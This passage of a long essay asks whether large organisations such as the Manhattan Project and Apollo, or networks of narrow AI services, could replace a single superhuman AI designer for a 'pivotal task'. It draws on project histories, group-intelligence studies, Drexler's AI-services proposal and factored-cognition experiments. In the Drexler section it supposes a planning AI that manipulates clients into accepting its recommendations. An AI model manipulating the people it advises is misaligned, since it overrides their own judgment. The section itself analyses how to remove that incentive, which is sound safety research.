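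Lenfle's view that combining the plants "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb" may be too strong. Gosling describes the contribution of the two diffusion plants in the spring of 1945 as small, and notes that Y-12 was becoming more efficient. K-25's share grew later in the year, but neither account shows how much uranium Y-12 would have made by August on its own. The combination certainly sped up production, and with only one uranium bomb due that summer, a delay of a few weeks would have mattered.

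The enrichment plants fitted together easily because they all made the same thing, uranium with a larger share of uranium-235. Only the amount and the enrichment level mattered when uranium passed from one plant to another. Nobody had planned this. Los Alamos could not combine the gun and implosion bombs in the same way, so it had to choose between them or finish each separately.

### DuPont's spare tubes

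The engineers at Hanford had no rival method to fall back on. The first full-scale reactor, B Reactor, started on 26 September 1944 and shut down on its own the next day. Fermi and his colleagues worked through the night and traced the problem to xenon, a gas that forms in the uranium as the reactor runs.

One form of xenon absorbs neutrons very readily. As it built up, it absorbed neutrons needed for the chain reaction, until the reaction stopped. Over the following hours the xenon decayed into something harmless to the reaction, the reactor restarted, and more xenon formed. Running at low power would have produced too little plutonium, so the remedy was to add more uranium, which gave the reactor enough neutrons to sustain the chain reaction despite the xenon.

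DuPont's engineers had built the reactor with more uranium tubes than the physicists' design called for, about 500 more according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*. Some scientists had complained that the company was too cautious. Crawford Greenewalt, the DuPont manager who worked with the Chicago laboratory, later said that the extra capacity "saved us". With the additional tubes loaded, the reactor could run at a useful power, and on Christmas Day workers discharged its first batch of irradiated uranium.

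Participants have disagreed about who deserves credit for the tubes. The physicist John Wheeler had warned that a fission product might poison the reaction, according to Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. The Nuclear Museum attributes the tubes to George Graves, a DuPont engineer, acting at Wheeler's urging, and reprints a colleague's poem in which Graves demands "stuff to spare" in case the scientists have missed something. Graves himself said there was "some mythology" about the tubes in a 1986 interview, transcribed on the museum's site. Bankoff (2004), who also took part, writes in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that well-known histories have played down the role of DuPont's engineers.

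Wheeler's warning complicates the claim that the project faced unforeseeable uncertainty. He had warned of the danger before the reactor ran, just as Seaborg had warned of plutonium-240, but neither could say how large the effect would be. Planners in 1943 had more warnings than they could investigate and no way to tell which were serious. Lenfle's term suits the research on plutonium as a whole better than the two most famous surprises.

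The spare tubes would have helped against almost anything that absorbed neutrons, so nobody had to identify the right danger. Similarly, Low's 1,000 pounds of spare weight in the command module later helped with changes that nobody had predicted. But engineers can provide this kind of spare capacity only when they know what they might run short of.

### What only an explosion could settle

Los Alamos probably froze the implosion design on 28 February 1945, and Oppenheimer set up a committee to push it to completion. According to *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019), the laboratory's scientists lacked a theory of what they were testing, adequate instruments for measuring it, and an organisation set up to do the work. They had to develop all three together.

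The Los Alamos scientists could test the pieces of an implosion separately but could not calculate with confidence whether the pieces together would produce a nuclear explosion. Oppenheimer asked to detonate a complete bomb. Groves disliked using up so much costly plutonium but reluctantly agreed. The test, which Oppenheimer called Trinity, succeeded on 16 July 1945.

Nobody ran a full test of the uranium bomb before Hiroshima. Experiments with prototypes in late 1944 had eased doubts about the gun, and on the timetable Groves gave Marshall, a full test would have used up the only uranium bomb available that summer. Groves wrote that even after Trinity he could not be sure uranium-235 would behave as plutonium had, though he knew of no reason why it should be very different. He was willing to rely on calculation and partial tests for the gun, which his engineers understood, but not for implosion.

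Mueller used similar reasoning when he decided to fly every stage of the Saturn V at once. But he could compare the flight with thousands of predicted measurements, and his engineers would have learned from a failure which predictions were wrong. If Trinity had failed, the physicists might not have known which part of their theory to doubt.

### Choosing, switching and combining

Most writers before Lenfle treated parallel approaches as a way of postponing a choice. A manager funds several options, learns more and keeps the best. Lenfle thinks this describes the Manhattan Project only until the middle of 1944. Until then, plutonium was a backup for uranium, implosion for the gun, and one uranium plant for another. The crisis forced Groves and Oppenheimer to move people from the gun to implosion, add thermal diffusion, which had not been one of the options, and combine plants that had been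 competitors.

The outcome also shows how little the rankings of late 1942 were worth.

| Route | How the leaders rated it in late 1942 | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Cancelled in November | Nothing |
| Gaseous diffusion | Third in mid-November, first in the Lewis review | Fed the electromagnetic plant from March 1945 |
| Electromagnetic | Among the leaders, then worth only a small plant | Made the final product for the Hiroshima bomb |
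| Thermal diffusion | Not in the running | Supplied the first step of enrichment in 1945 |
| Plutonium reactor | DuPont thought success by 1945 unlikely | Supplied the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs |

None of these routes was clearly the best. A manager who kept only the highest-rated one in December 1942 would have chosen gaseous diffusion, whose plant was not finished until the month the war ended.

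Lenfle studies a single project, chosen partly because it succeeded, and he says its leaders had almost unlimited resources. A project that funded every option and still failed would teach different lessons. His evidence does show that the options were worth more than their individual chances of success suggested, because people could use the results of one in another. This required someone who could see across the projects, and Oppenheimer and Groves were among the few who could, because Groves had restricted most other people to information about their own work.

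*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, a more abstract study, suggests limits to this method. It uses computer simulations of a team searching for a good solution among many interacting choices. The team can either run several independent trials and keep the best, or change a single approach as it learns. Learning does better when the team faces unforeseeable uncertainty and cannot test its work in realistic conditions. Extra trials may lose their value as the problem becomes more complex, because each one tells the team less.

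The simulations model companies developing products, not a wartime race, in which learning one thing at a time might have taken too long. But the plutonium gun is a fair example of the problem they describe. The cyclotron samples were an unrealistic test, and for a year they made the gun look better than it was. Los Alamos needed parallel approaches to have an alternative to the gun, and it needed realistic material to learn that it had to switch.

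### What later managers forgot

RAND's economists drew some of these lessons in the 1950s. Burton Klein and William Meckling contrasted Mr Optimizer, who tries to find the best design at the outset, with Mr Skeptic, who commits money in stages and keeps his program flexible while he learns. They preferred Mr Skeptic.

Lenfle and Loch (2010), in *Lost Roots*, argue that the profession of project management nevertheless followed Mr Optimizer. The projects of the 1940s and 1950s that supposedly founded it began with goals that no one could then achieve, and succeeded through parallel trials and repeated revision. In the 1960s Robert McNamara's Department of Defense emphasised control instead. Codes from the department and NASA, and later training from the Project Management Institute, a professional body, taught managers to define the goal first and then work through fixed phases. Lenfle and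 Loch say this makes managers uncomfortable with methods like Groves's.

Their account explains why many people now describe the bomb project as an early Apollo, but it gives less weight to why managers wanted control. The Air Force's engineers in the 1950s knew roughly what a missile had to do, but lacked a reliable way to make thousands of parts work together. Control was a sensible response to that problem, though it would be a mistake to apply it to a problem like plutonium in 1943. In a later chapter, *Has Megaproject management lost its way?*, Lenfle and Loch (2017) caution that some of the old successes may not be repeatable, because huge projects then served "national priorities" and had fewer interested parties to satisfy.

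Polaris, the submarine-launched missile that the US Navy developed from the mid-1950s, offers the clearest contrast in this literature. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* argues against the habit of grouping the two projects together as radical innovations. Polaris's managers concentrated on controlling the design process, while Groves's managers explored several solutions at once. The paper attributes this difference to the kind of knowledge each project started with.

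That seems right as an account of where each project began, but each big project used both methods. By July 1944 the uranium gun had become an engineering job that could have been run like Polaris, but implosion, in the same laboratory, could not have been. Apollo's managers also compared several routes to the Moon. They could do this on paper because they could calculate a spacecraft's weight before anyone built it, whereas Groves had to build his uranium processes to compare them.

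### Whether this was systems engineering

Systems engineering starts by defining the whole system, but Groves could define his only by its purpose, which was to produce a bomb that an aircraft could drop before the war ended. He and Oppenheimer could not set firm requirements for most of the parts. Several times they worked backwards, choosing a design to suit the plutonium they had received or reordering the plants to suit what each turned out to produce.

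The Manhattan Project used methods closer to Apollo's where its scientists knew enough. The B-29 already existed, so Parsons's group could find out what size and shape of bomb it would carry. By March 1944 the group had built two full-sized bomb models and begun testing them with B-29s, although nobody yet knew whether the insides of either would work. One was for the plutonium gun and became useless four months later. After the design freeze in February 1945, Los Alamos worked to fixed designs and dates for the rest of the program.

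The Manhattan Project therefore shows how to reach the point where systems engineering can start, but it is a poor model of systems engineering itself. An organisation that copied only its last six months would have nothing to integrate. One that copied Apollo's change boards in 1943 would have spent its time protecting the plutonium gun, a design that proved unworkable in 1944.

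## What a unified superhuman designer would have that an organisation lacks

Nobody in either program could have designed the bomb or the Moon rocket alone, yet both worked. Whether this shows that an organisation could replace a superhuman designer depends on what "replace" means. It could mean reaching the same result, such as putting a crew on the Moon, reaching it as fast, or finding the same design, even one that no ordinary engineer would think of.

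An organisation can reach its goal without matching a superhuman designer's speed or ability to find better designs. If such a designer had taken over Apollo on the day of Kennedy's speech in May 1961, it might have settled that afternoon on lunar-orbit rendezvous, which NASA took more than thirteen months to choose, or on a better scheme that none of NASA's committees considered. NASA's slower process was enough to land crews on the Moon, but it would not have been enough if somebody else had been about to finish a dangerous machine, or if the only workable scheme had been one that people could not find.

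### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014), including speed and quality superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. An engineer who thought a thousand times faster would finish a year's thinking in under nine hours, but would still have to wait as long as anyone else for a vibration test. A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom compares this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals.

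A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many general fields, according to the definition the EA Forum takes from Bostrom's book. It does best at work that people can divide and do at the same time. The Lifeboat Foundation's account of Bostrom's idea gives two examples: building a space shuttle, where different engineers take different components, and running a hamburger chain, where different staff run different restaurants.

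Apollo and the Manhattan Project resemble collective superintelligence but fall short of Bostrom's definition. Each could do one enormous job that no individual could, but had no special ability in most other fields. AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent* makes the same point about companies.

The exceptional ideas in the two programs came from individuals. Von Neumann was only visiting Los Alamos when he suggested a faster implosion. The laboratory gave him a problem worth thinking about and had people who could follow up his idea. According to AISafety.info, more people probably can't make up for the lack of such an individual. Its guess is that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though nobody can test this.

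Groves saved time by overlapping stages of work, but this only helps with work that people can share. If a job takes one person ten months and he can hand out nine of them, unlimited help still leaves one month. A machine might be able to shorten that last month too. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, gives a guess that a circuit could work out whether a neuron fires in not much more than a thousand steps, though scientists have not agreed on a figure. At a billion steps a second, that would take about a microsecond. The gap between signals from a neuron that fires a hundred times a second is ten thousand times as long. This compares only hardware, so we cannot infer from it how fast a real machine would design a rocket.

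The reading group's summary also argues that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, because it could work on the parts in turn without stopping to explain them to anybody. The summary considers one exception, that the members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but dismisses it because a single fast mind could vary its approach too. That dismissal seems too quick. DuPont's engineers gave the Hanford reactor spare tubes because they suspected that the physicists had missed something, and a single mind would have had to suspect its own work to do the same.

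### Groups against individuals

There is good evidence that groups outperform individuals at many kinds of thinking. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a survey by a research group that studies the future of AI, lists several reasons. A large accounting firm can prepare more tax returns than one accountant. Specialists can make things together that none of them could make alone, and they can teach one another faster than each could learn by trial and error. Group members also catch each other's mistakes, and the average of their separate estimates is usually more reliable than one person's estimate because random errors cancel.

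Groves could not have improved the factor-of-ten estimate he was given in Chicago by averaging the scientists' judgements, because they all lacked the same measurements and so their errors were not independent.

Most of the experiments in the survey favour groups. Gurnee (1936) found that groups learned mazes faster than individuals and with fewer wrong turns. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better at completing vocabulary tests and limericks and at solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. Making a crossword is closer to design than the other tasks, because most letters have to fit two words at once, but this is only one result. Taylor and Faust (1952) found that groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

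Shaw (1932) gave logical and verbal problems to individuals and to groups of four. On the problems that anybody managed to solve, the groups did much better, mainly because they succeeded more often. Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen without anybody thinking better than usual. Let q be the chance that one person solves a problem. If a group needs only one member to find the answer, and recognises it, then four people succeed with probability:

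1 − (1 − q)⁴

For q = 0.3 this is about 0.76. Dividing the problem into steps helps further. Suppose it has three steps, and each person has a 0.3 chance of getting any one of them right. One person working alone solves the whole problem about 3 times in 100 (0.3³). Four people who all try each step, and can check the answer before starting the next, solve it about 44 times in 100 (0.76³), or about sixteen times as often.

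If individuals have no chance of finding one of the steps (q = 0), the group has no chance of solving the problem, however many people join it. Nobody solved the last two of Shaw's problems, alone or in a group. Group members rejected one another's bad suggestions on those problems, which was useful but did not give them the right answer.

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are generally better than others by giving groups of two to five people a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and a game of draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. This general ability depended more on how well the members worked together than on their average intelligence or that of the cleverest member.

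Later researchers have disputed the second finding. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, tested 312 people in three studies and found that members' individual IQs accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others (2021) then pooled 22 studies in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* and again found that how members collaborated mattered more than their individual skill. The dispute matters to a manager deciding whether to concentrate on recruiting or organising, and Oppenheimer worked hard at both. It is less relevant to superhuman designers, because these studies mainly compare groups with other groups, and the groups were tiny and worked together only briefly.

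### Are organisations already superintelligent?

Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, draws a stronger conclusion from the success of groups, arguing that corporations are artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to general audiences, describes a popular version of this view in his video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. People who hold it call corporations misaligned superintelligences because they outperform individuals at many kinds of thinking and pursue goals that differ from humanity's.

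Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superhuman AI, thinks the label is wrong. His test is *instrumental efficiency*. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can never find a better way to achieve the agent's goals than the one the agent has chosen. A grandmaster should regard a modern chess program this way, so if it makes a strange move, he should conclude that the move is better than he thought.

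Nobody has to treat a company as instrumentally efficient. Its share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a policy that outsiders had long known to be a mistake. A comment under the survey on AI Impacts' website makes this case and applies it to engineering. If companies were instrumentally efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant that people can imagine just by writing a good enough contract.

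NASA would have failed this test too. Houbolt saw a better route to the Moon than the one his agency was planning, and Roth saw the danger of fire in pure oxygen years before the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to write, argues that on some tasks an organisation can do little better than its ablest member. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have found its strongest player, but it probably would not have played much better than that player, and so would have lost to the world champion. Work that many people can do in parallel is different, and Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But according to the article, choosing a company's overall strategy is more like Go, and companies are usually worse at it than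 their cleverest employee.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of AISafety.info's article suggests that people could get around this limit by following a procedure that makes their interactions emulate a mind greater than any of their own. This is true in principle, since people with pencils can carry out any computation. But somebody would have to write the procedure, and following it could be very slow. If producing one word of such a mind's reasoning took a trillion multiplications, a million clerks, each doing one every ten seconds without a break, would need nearly four months per word.

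The reply printed under Yudkowsky's argument on AI Impacts' page concedes that corporations are probably nowhere near as dangerous as a superintelligence could be. But it argues that efficiency is relative, because a company may be inefficient compared with a whole market and still choose better than some smaller group of people. The reply also defends studying institutions on the grounds that history may contain cases in which people tried to constrain an institution that would later outperform them.

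The reply is right that efficiency depends on the comparison. Another reason not to read too much into outsiders' corrections is that spotting a mistake is much easier than doing the whole job. Houbolt could see what was wrong with NASA's plan, but he could not have built the Saturn V. Yudkowsky's argument therefore leaves open whether an organisation could achieve the same result as a superhuman designer. It is much stronger evidence that the organisation would not find the same design, because whenever an outsider correctly points out a mistake, the organisation has missed a better choice.

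### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the other side's moves. Each side had a day to move. About 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part over 62 moves, and more than 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 recommended moves. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. A core of 10 to 20 regular analysts worked together on a bulletin board, so very few people did most of the serious thinking.

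The most important coach was Irina Krush, who was 15. She read the bulletin board, corresponded with stronger players and published a tree of possible moves with the best arguments and refutations for each. The tree let people analyse separate branches without repeating one another's work. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the World played whatever she recommended. Her tenth move was new to chess, and Kasparov called it a great one. Other people supplied ideas too, including the grandmaster Jon Speelman, who wrote in The Independent's *Games* (1999) that the fifteenth move was his only contribution.

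Kasparov won, but in *Kasparov versus the World* Nielsen still considers the game convincing evidence that a large group can solve creative problems well beyond the ability of any member. None of the World's players was as strong as Kasparov, who said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. He could also read much of their discussion. In an earlier game of this kind, where there was far less coordination, the former champion Anatoly Karpov beat the voters easily.

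A tournament player commenting on Nielsen's essay was less impressed. He put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov, which by the standard formula gives her an expected score of 9 to 15 per cent against him in ordinary games. But he thought slow games narrow the gap, since everybody can consult books and move the pieces around while thinking. He had trouble beating players rated 1,000 points below him when they played by email. He also expected three grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov at this pace, which would make the other 50,000 people largely irrelevant. Both sides used computers and Kasparov also had human advisers, so the game was not purely a group against one mind.

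The World lost partly through poor coordination. On move 51 the bulletin board's choice narrowly lost the vote amid claims of ballot stuffing, and one member later showed that he could cast 5 per cent of the votes by himself. *Reinventing Discovery*, a Physics Today review of Nielsen's later book, says the move played instead gave Kasparov the advantage he needed. But Marko and Haworth identify move 54 as the one that certainly lost the game. Krush had recommended it, while Etienne Bacrot, another coach, had recommended one that would have drawn.

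The group therefore rejected the right answer at the decisive moment, because the voters trusted the person who had usually been right. The formula for Shaw's groups assumes that people recognise a correct answer when someone offers it. Here they could not, and even Kasparov did not find the winning route when he analysed the game straight afterwards. Four moves later, Krush's recommendation reached Microsoft too late to be posted, and the voters picked a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

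A chess move has to suit the whole position, so the World team could divide the search for good moves but not the choice between them. Judging by this game, Arbital's imaginary Go team would probably play somewhat better than its best player if it had a day for each move. We can't tell from one game how much better, and the game gives no reason to think another 50,000 voters would have helped.

### Engineers from 1850 and a nuclear reactor

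Chess players know the rules of their game, so a harder test for organisations is whether any number of engineers from 1850, however well organised, could have designed a nuclear reactor without knowing any nuclear physics.

Victorian engineers had some of what they needed to build a nuclear reactor. Chemists had known of uranium since 1789 and had isolated the metal in 1841. Fermi's reactor in Chicago was mostly a stack of graphite blocks with uranium inside, and it had no cooling system. Victorian workmen could have stacked the blocks, though they would probably have struggled to make the materials pure enough. The engineers' main difficulty would have been that they had no reason to build it, because nobody yet knew of radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896, or of the atomic nucleus, the neutron or fission.

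Nobody could have split the job into parts either. A manager in 1850 might have set up teams for boilers, pumps and brickwork, but he could not have set up a neutron team. If each engineer had, generously, one chance in a million of guessing that a heavy atom can split and release particles that split others, a million engineers would have had a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such guess. But their managers would have had no means of picking it out from a great many other strange proposals. Simon's thief could open the faulty safe because each dial clicked at the right setting, whereas the managers would have had no such sign that a guess was right.

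The managers would have done better to order experiments. In the late 1850s a French photographer, Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor, noticed that uranium salts darkened photographic plates, but nobody understood why for decades. An organisation that systematically placed every known substance beside a photographic plate would have found the effect sooner and could have followed it up. Given enough time, the engineers' successors would have built a reactor, as scientists did 92 years after 1850. The organisation in the thought experiment is too slow, and it can't find the design from what it already knows.

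It is less clear that a superhuman designer would have succeeded in 1850. Some people think a sufficiently good mind could have worked out the structure of atoms from evidence already available, such as the colours that metals give to a flame. Others reply that the observations of the time were consistent with many theories. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of superintelligence, points out that even unlimited cognitive ability is subject to physical law. A designer in 1850 would also have needed to measure how uranium and graphite absorb neutrons, as the Chicago physicists had to in 1942. Its advantage would probably have been knowing which few experiments to run, which could have saved decades.

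Whether an organisation could replace a superhuman designer also depends on the date. In 1934 Leo Szilard patented the idea of a neutron chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain one. Finding that element was a good job for an organisation, because teams could have tested the elements one by one. After the discovery of fission in December 1938, a modest group built a working reactor in less than four years. A large organisation can be useless for a task and sufficient for it a few years later, and the people involved may not know which is true at the time.

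### What one mind would have

A unified superhuman designer might lose some of its advantages over an organisation if its makers built it from many AI copies that exchanged messages.

- It could weigh trade-offs across all the parts at once. Low's board judged proposals as they arrived, with different specialists assessing different effects. One mind could change the bracket, the wall, the coolant pipe and the propellant load together and compare thousands of such combinations.
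- It would lose nothing in translation between specialists. The mismatched switches in Apollo 13's oxygen tank were a loss of this kind.
- It would know the reason for every requirement. The engineers at Oak Ridge had to wait for Feynman to explain theirs.
- It could redraw the boundaries between parts without moving people, rewriting contracts or upsetting anyone. NASA's choice of route to the Moon affected how much work von Braun's centre would get.
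- It could give the whole design the conceptual integrity that Brooks wanted, even for a machine too complicated for any person to hold in mind.
- It could think faster at work that nobody can divide. Arbital observes that hiring more people gives a company no such advantage.
- It might improve its own methods of thinking. A company can train its engineers and buy them better tools, but it cannot redesign their brains.

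## The argument from the two programs, and whether it fits a pivotal task

An organisation can do without most of the advantages of a single superhuman mind if the job in front of it doesn't require them. The argument that people with narrow AI tools could carry out a pivotal task has six premises:

1. The Manhattan Project and Apollo produced designs that no one person could have produced.
2. They did this by splitting the work among specialists and joining the results.
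3. People could split and join a pivotal task in the same way.
4. Narrow AI tools could do the specialists' share of the work.
5. People could join the tools' results and check them.
6. Somebody with enough money and authority could finish in time.

If all six premises are true, nobody has to build a unified superhuman designer. But small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gives each of the last four an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only about a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴).

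The history supports the claim that no one person could have produced the designs, although some of the decisive ideas came from individuals such as Houbolt and von Neumann. The claim about splitting and joining the work fits Apollo well but leaves out much of what Groves did. He also funded rival methods, and his scientists moved to implosion when the plutonium gun failed.

Both programs are also famous because they succeeded. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Separate contractors worked on the engines and the airframe, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Shielding that could protect the crew made the aircraft so heavy that it needed a more powerful reactor, which needed more shielding. Anyone who argues from the Moon landing needs a reason to think a pivotal task would be more like Apollo than like the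 nuclear-powered aircraft.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made the fullest case that advanced AI could consist of many bounded parts. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI systems as providers of *services*. A translation system may know a great deal about the world and translate better than any person, but its job ends when it delivers the translation. Developers keep adding services, including some that help to develop new ones, until the collection can learn to do any kind of intellectual work. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*. He argues that such a collection would itself be general intelligence, without any single agent that pursues its own goals.

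Drexler's main example is engineering design. When a client wants a new pump, one service talks to the client and turns sketches and wishes into an informal description. Another turns this into a formal specification. A third proposes candidate pumps, simulates them, scores them against the specification and tries again, drawing on a library of earlier designs. Other systems screen the best candidates before anybody builds one. Drexler points out that human engineers already organise design in much this way. A single general agent would have to carry out all these steps too, and combining them in one machine would only make them harder to see.

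Drexler also disputes that human oversight must slow such a system down. The designers need the client's opinions, so asking for them is part of the work.

A planning system might still manipulate its clients, and Drexler suggests a way to remove the incentive. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 units to a client, who has a 30 per cent chance of following it, and plan B would be worth 6, with a 90 per cent chance. A system trained to maximise the results it gets will recommend B (an expected 5.4 units against 3), and it will gain by persuading the client to accept whatever it recommends. A system trained to maximise a plan's value *given that the client follows it* will recommend A, and it will gain nothing from persuasion because the chance of acceptance no longer affects the calculation. Drexler concedes that competition could undo this, because developers competing for customers may end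 up selling the most appealing advice.

Apollo's specialists were human, but each of Drexler's services may be far better than any human at its task. He therefore supports the premise that people can divide a very large job among bounded systems, but gives less support to the idea that modest tools would be enough. He accepts that anybody with comprehensive services could use them to build a dangerous general agent, but argues that people would by then have superhuman advice and security services to protect them. This world might be safer, but the services would not by themselves end the dangerous period, which a pivotal act must do.

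Drexler returned to the subject after large language models arrived, arguing in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) that specialisation is also cheaper. The cost of training a model grows with its size multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers usually increase both together, so the cost rises roughly with the square of the size. For the price of training one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned), a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, which together would have ten times as many parameters.

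Something has to direct these specialists, so Drexler treats generality as "a specialized role". A large model keeps track of the whole job and decides which specialist to call, much as a prime contractor does when it builds an aircraft from other firms' parts. North American was a prime contractor too, and Phillips found that its program managers did not control the interfaces between their own departments. The role therefore exists, but Apollo's history shows how hard it is to fill. Drexler says that high coordination costs have held specialised systems back, and he expects AI to take over the coordinating. His evidence that industry is already moving this way includes an AI-written summary that he says he did not check.

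He has also acknowledged that language models surprised him. In 2019 he expected separate systems for separate services, but developers have since built single models that translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still sees no good reason to build a powerful unitary agent, though he thinks people will probably build one anyway.

### Design and inquiry

The design loop in Drexler's example depends on simulation. A service can reject a bad pump design without building the pump only because engineers know how fluids and metals behave. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), a book about nanotechnology, Drexler explains why this knowledge matters by contrasting engineering design with scientific inquiry.

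In science, information flows from physical things to ideas, as when a scientist measures plutonium to develop a theory of how it behaves. In engineering design, it flows from an idea of what the machine should do, through drawings, to a physical object. A scientific theory should hold wherever it applies, so a single reliable measurement can refute it. A designer can choose among thousands of candidates and needs only one that works in the conditions it will meet.

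Designers can also allow for what they don't know by leaving a safety margin. Someone who builds a bridge doesn't need to know the exact strength of each beam if every beam can carry several times its load. A scientist who wants to find out how strong the beam is can't use a margin in this way.

In these terms, the builders of the Saturn V were mostly designing, while the people who measured plutonium's properties were mostly inquiring. A network of AI services working from the misleading plutonium samples of 1943 would have designed a gun-type bomb that could not work, however well it did the design work.

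Drexler does think that services can help with inquiry. He argues that AI systems could take over much of biomedical research, including experiments, modelling and project management, while regulators, doctors and patients keep control of the decisions that affect people. That discussion is mainly about safety. He shows that nobody would need to give one machine the goal of curing cancer, which it might misinterpret. Whether researchers can divide a problem that nobody yet understands is a separate question, and other writers have been much more pessimistic about it.

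### Wentworth on scarce interfaces

John Wentworth's objection grew out of a proposal by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano imagined a person who has a short time to answer a question but can pass parts of it to copies of himself. Each copy can do the same, without limit. If developers trained an AI to imitate this tree of people, they might get a system far more capable than one person and still trustworthy. In a post he labelled an uncharitable rant, Wentworth called the arrangement an infinite bureaucracy.

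He thinks that people are bad at dividing intellectual problems, because clean places to split a problem are rare and hard to find. One of his examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually get a better contract, because much of what an owner wants never reaches the lawyer he hires. This problem persists even though people have had centuries to solve it and a great deal of money at stake.

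Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, and cites assembly lines. But aligning AI this way requires dividing every subproblem, and every part of every subproblem, and a single failure can spoil the result. If a project has fifty subproblems and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of dividing cleanly, the chance that all fifty do is about 8 per cent.

Wei Dai replied that human organisations work badly largely because their members want different things, a problem that copies of one person would not have. Economists' standard explanations of why firms exist and why markets are inefficient depend on such conflicts. Wentworth answered that he had worked at companies of about twenty people where hardly anyone was trying to get credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

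Another participant supported Wentworth with an example from a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. The negotiations ended when they agreed that anyone could go out if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They had mainly lacked information, and from the price, each person could work out how much an outing would burden the others.

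Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a better point on the other side. A company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, so an elaborate procedure takes more training as the company grows. Developers who use many copies of one AI model need to work out the procedure only once. Wentworth accepted this, but said that anyone relying on it should test it soon.

A commenter with experience on engineering teams wrote that ten people can design a more complicated device than any one of them could, provided they explain things to each other constantly, but that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. He often found that the best answer to a problem with a laser was to change the software, or to discover that the customer's requirement was slightly different from what everyone had thought. An engineer who knew only about lasers would not have considered either.

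Wentworth's objection is strongest against arrangements in which each person has little time and sees only a small question. On Apollo, Grumman's engineers worked on the lunar module for years, met the engineers on the other side of each interface and could look up the whole mission in three volumes. A subproblem that nobody can divide stops Christiano's tree if it takes longer than one person's turn, but it stops a program like Apollo only if the best small team cannot solve it with years to work and any tools it likes.

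The premise that people could split a pivotal task is therefore easier to defend if it means that each indivisible piece must be small enough for some close team to handle. Houbolt's scheme for reaching the Moon was such a piece, because one person could understand it and most of the specialists had to wait for it. But nobody can check this condition in advance for a task whose pieces are still unknown. It would not have held for a million engineers trying to build a nuclear reactor in 1850.

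### Ten minutes at a time

Researchers have tested an extreme version of splitting called *factored cognition*, in which a hard intellectual problem is divided into self-contained parts so that someone can solve each part without knowing what the whole is for. Ought, a research organisation that worked on the idea, lists a relay among its projects in *Factored Cognition*. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans described the results in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*.

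Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the team's shared notes and code to a player who had never seen the problem. The website could confirm a correct answer, so nobody had to judge whether a team had succeeded.

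The players began 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours (288 turns), or about 72 minutes per problem. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay therefore solved a tenth of the problems in roughly the time individuals might have needed for most of them. This comparison is rough, because players were spread thinly across the problems and abandoned many of the chains early. Only 25 problems had more than five turns. Goldhaber and Evans also warn that they did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and that players might have improved with practice.

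The longest chain had 41 turns, or nearly seven hours. The players made substantial progress but never found a mistake in one line of the program. Someone with ten minutes could hardly read the program, let alone search it for mistakes. On another problem, the players missed the right answer by about one part in a hundred million.

A participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took his whole turn to read. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that he could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So the relay worked when somebody had already found a good interface. Players invented ways of helping each other, such as marking which notes to ignore, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of solving the problem.

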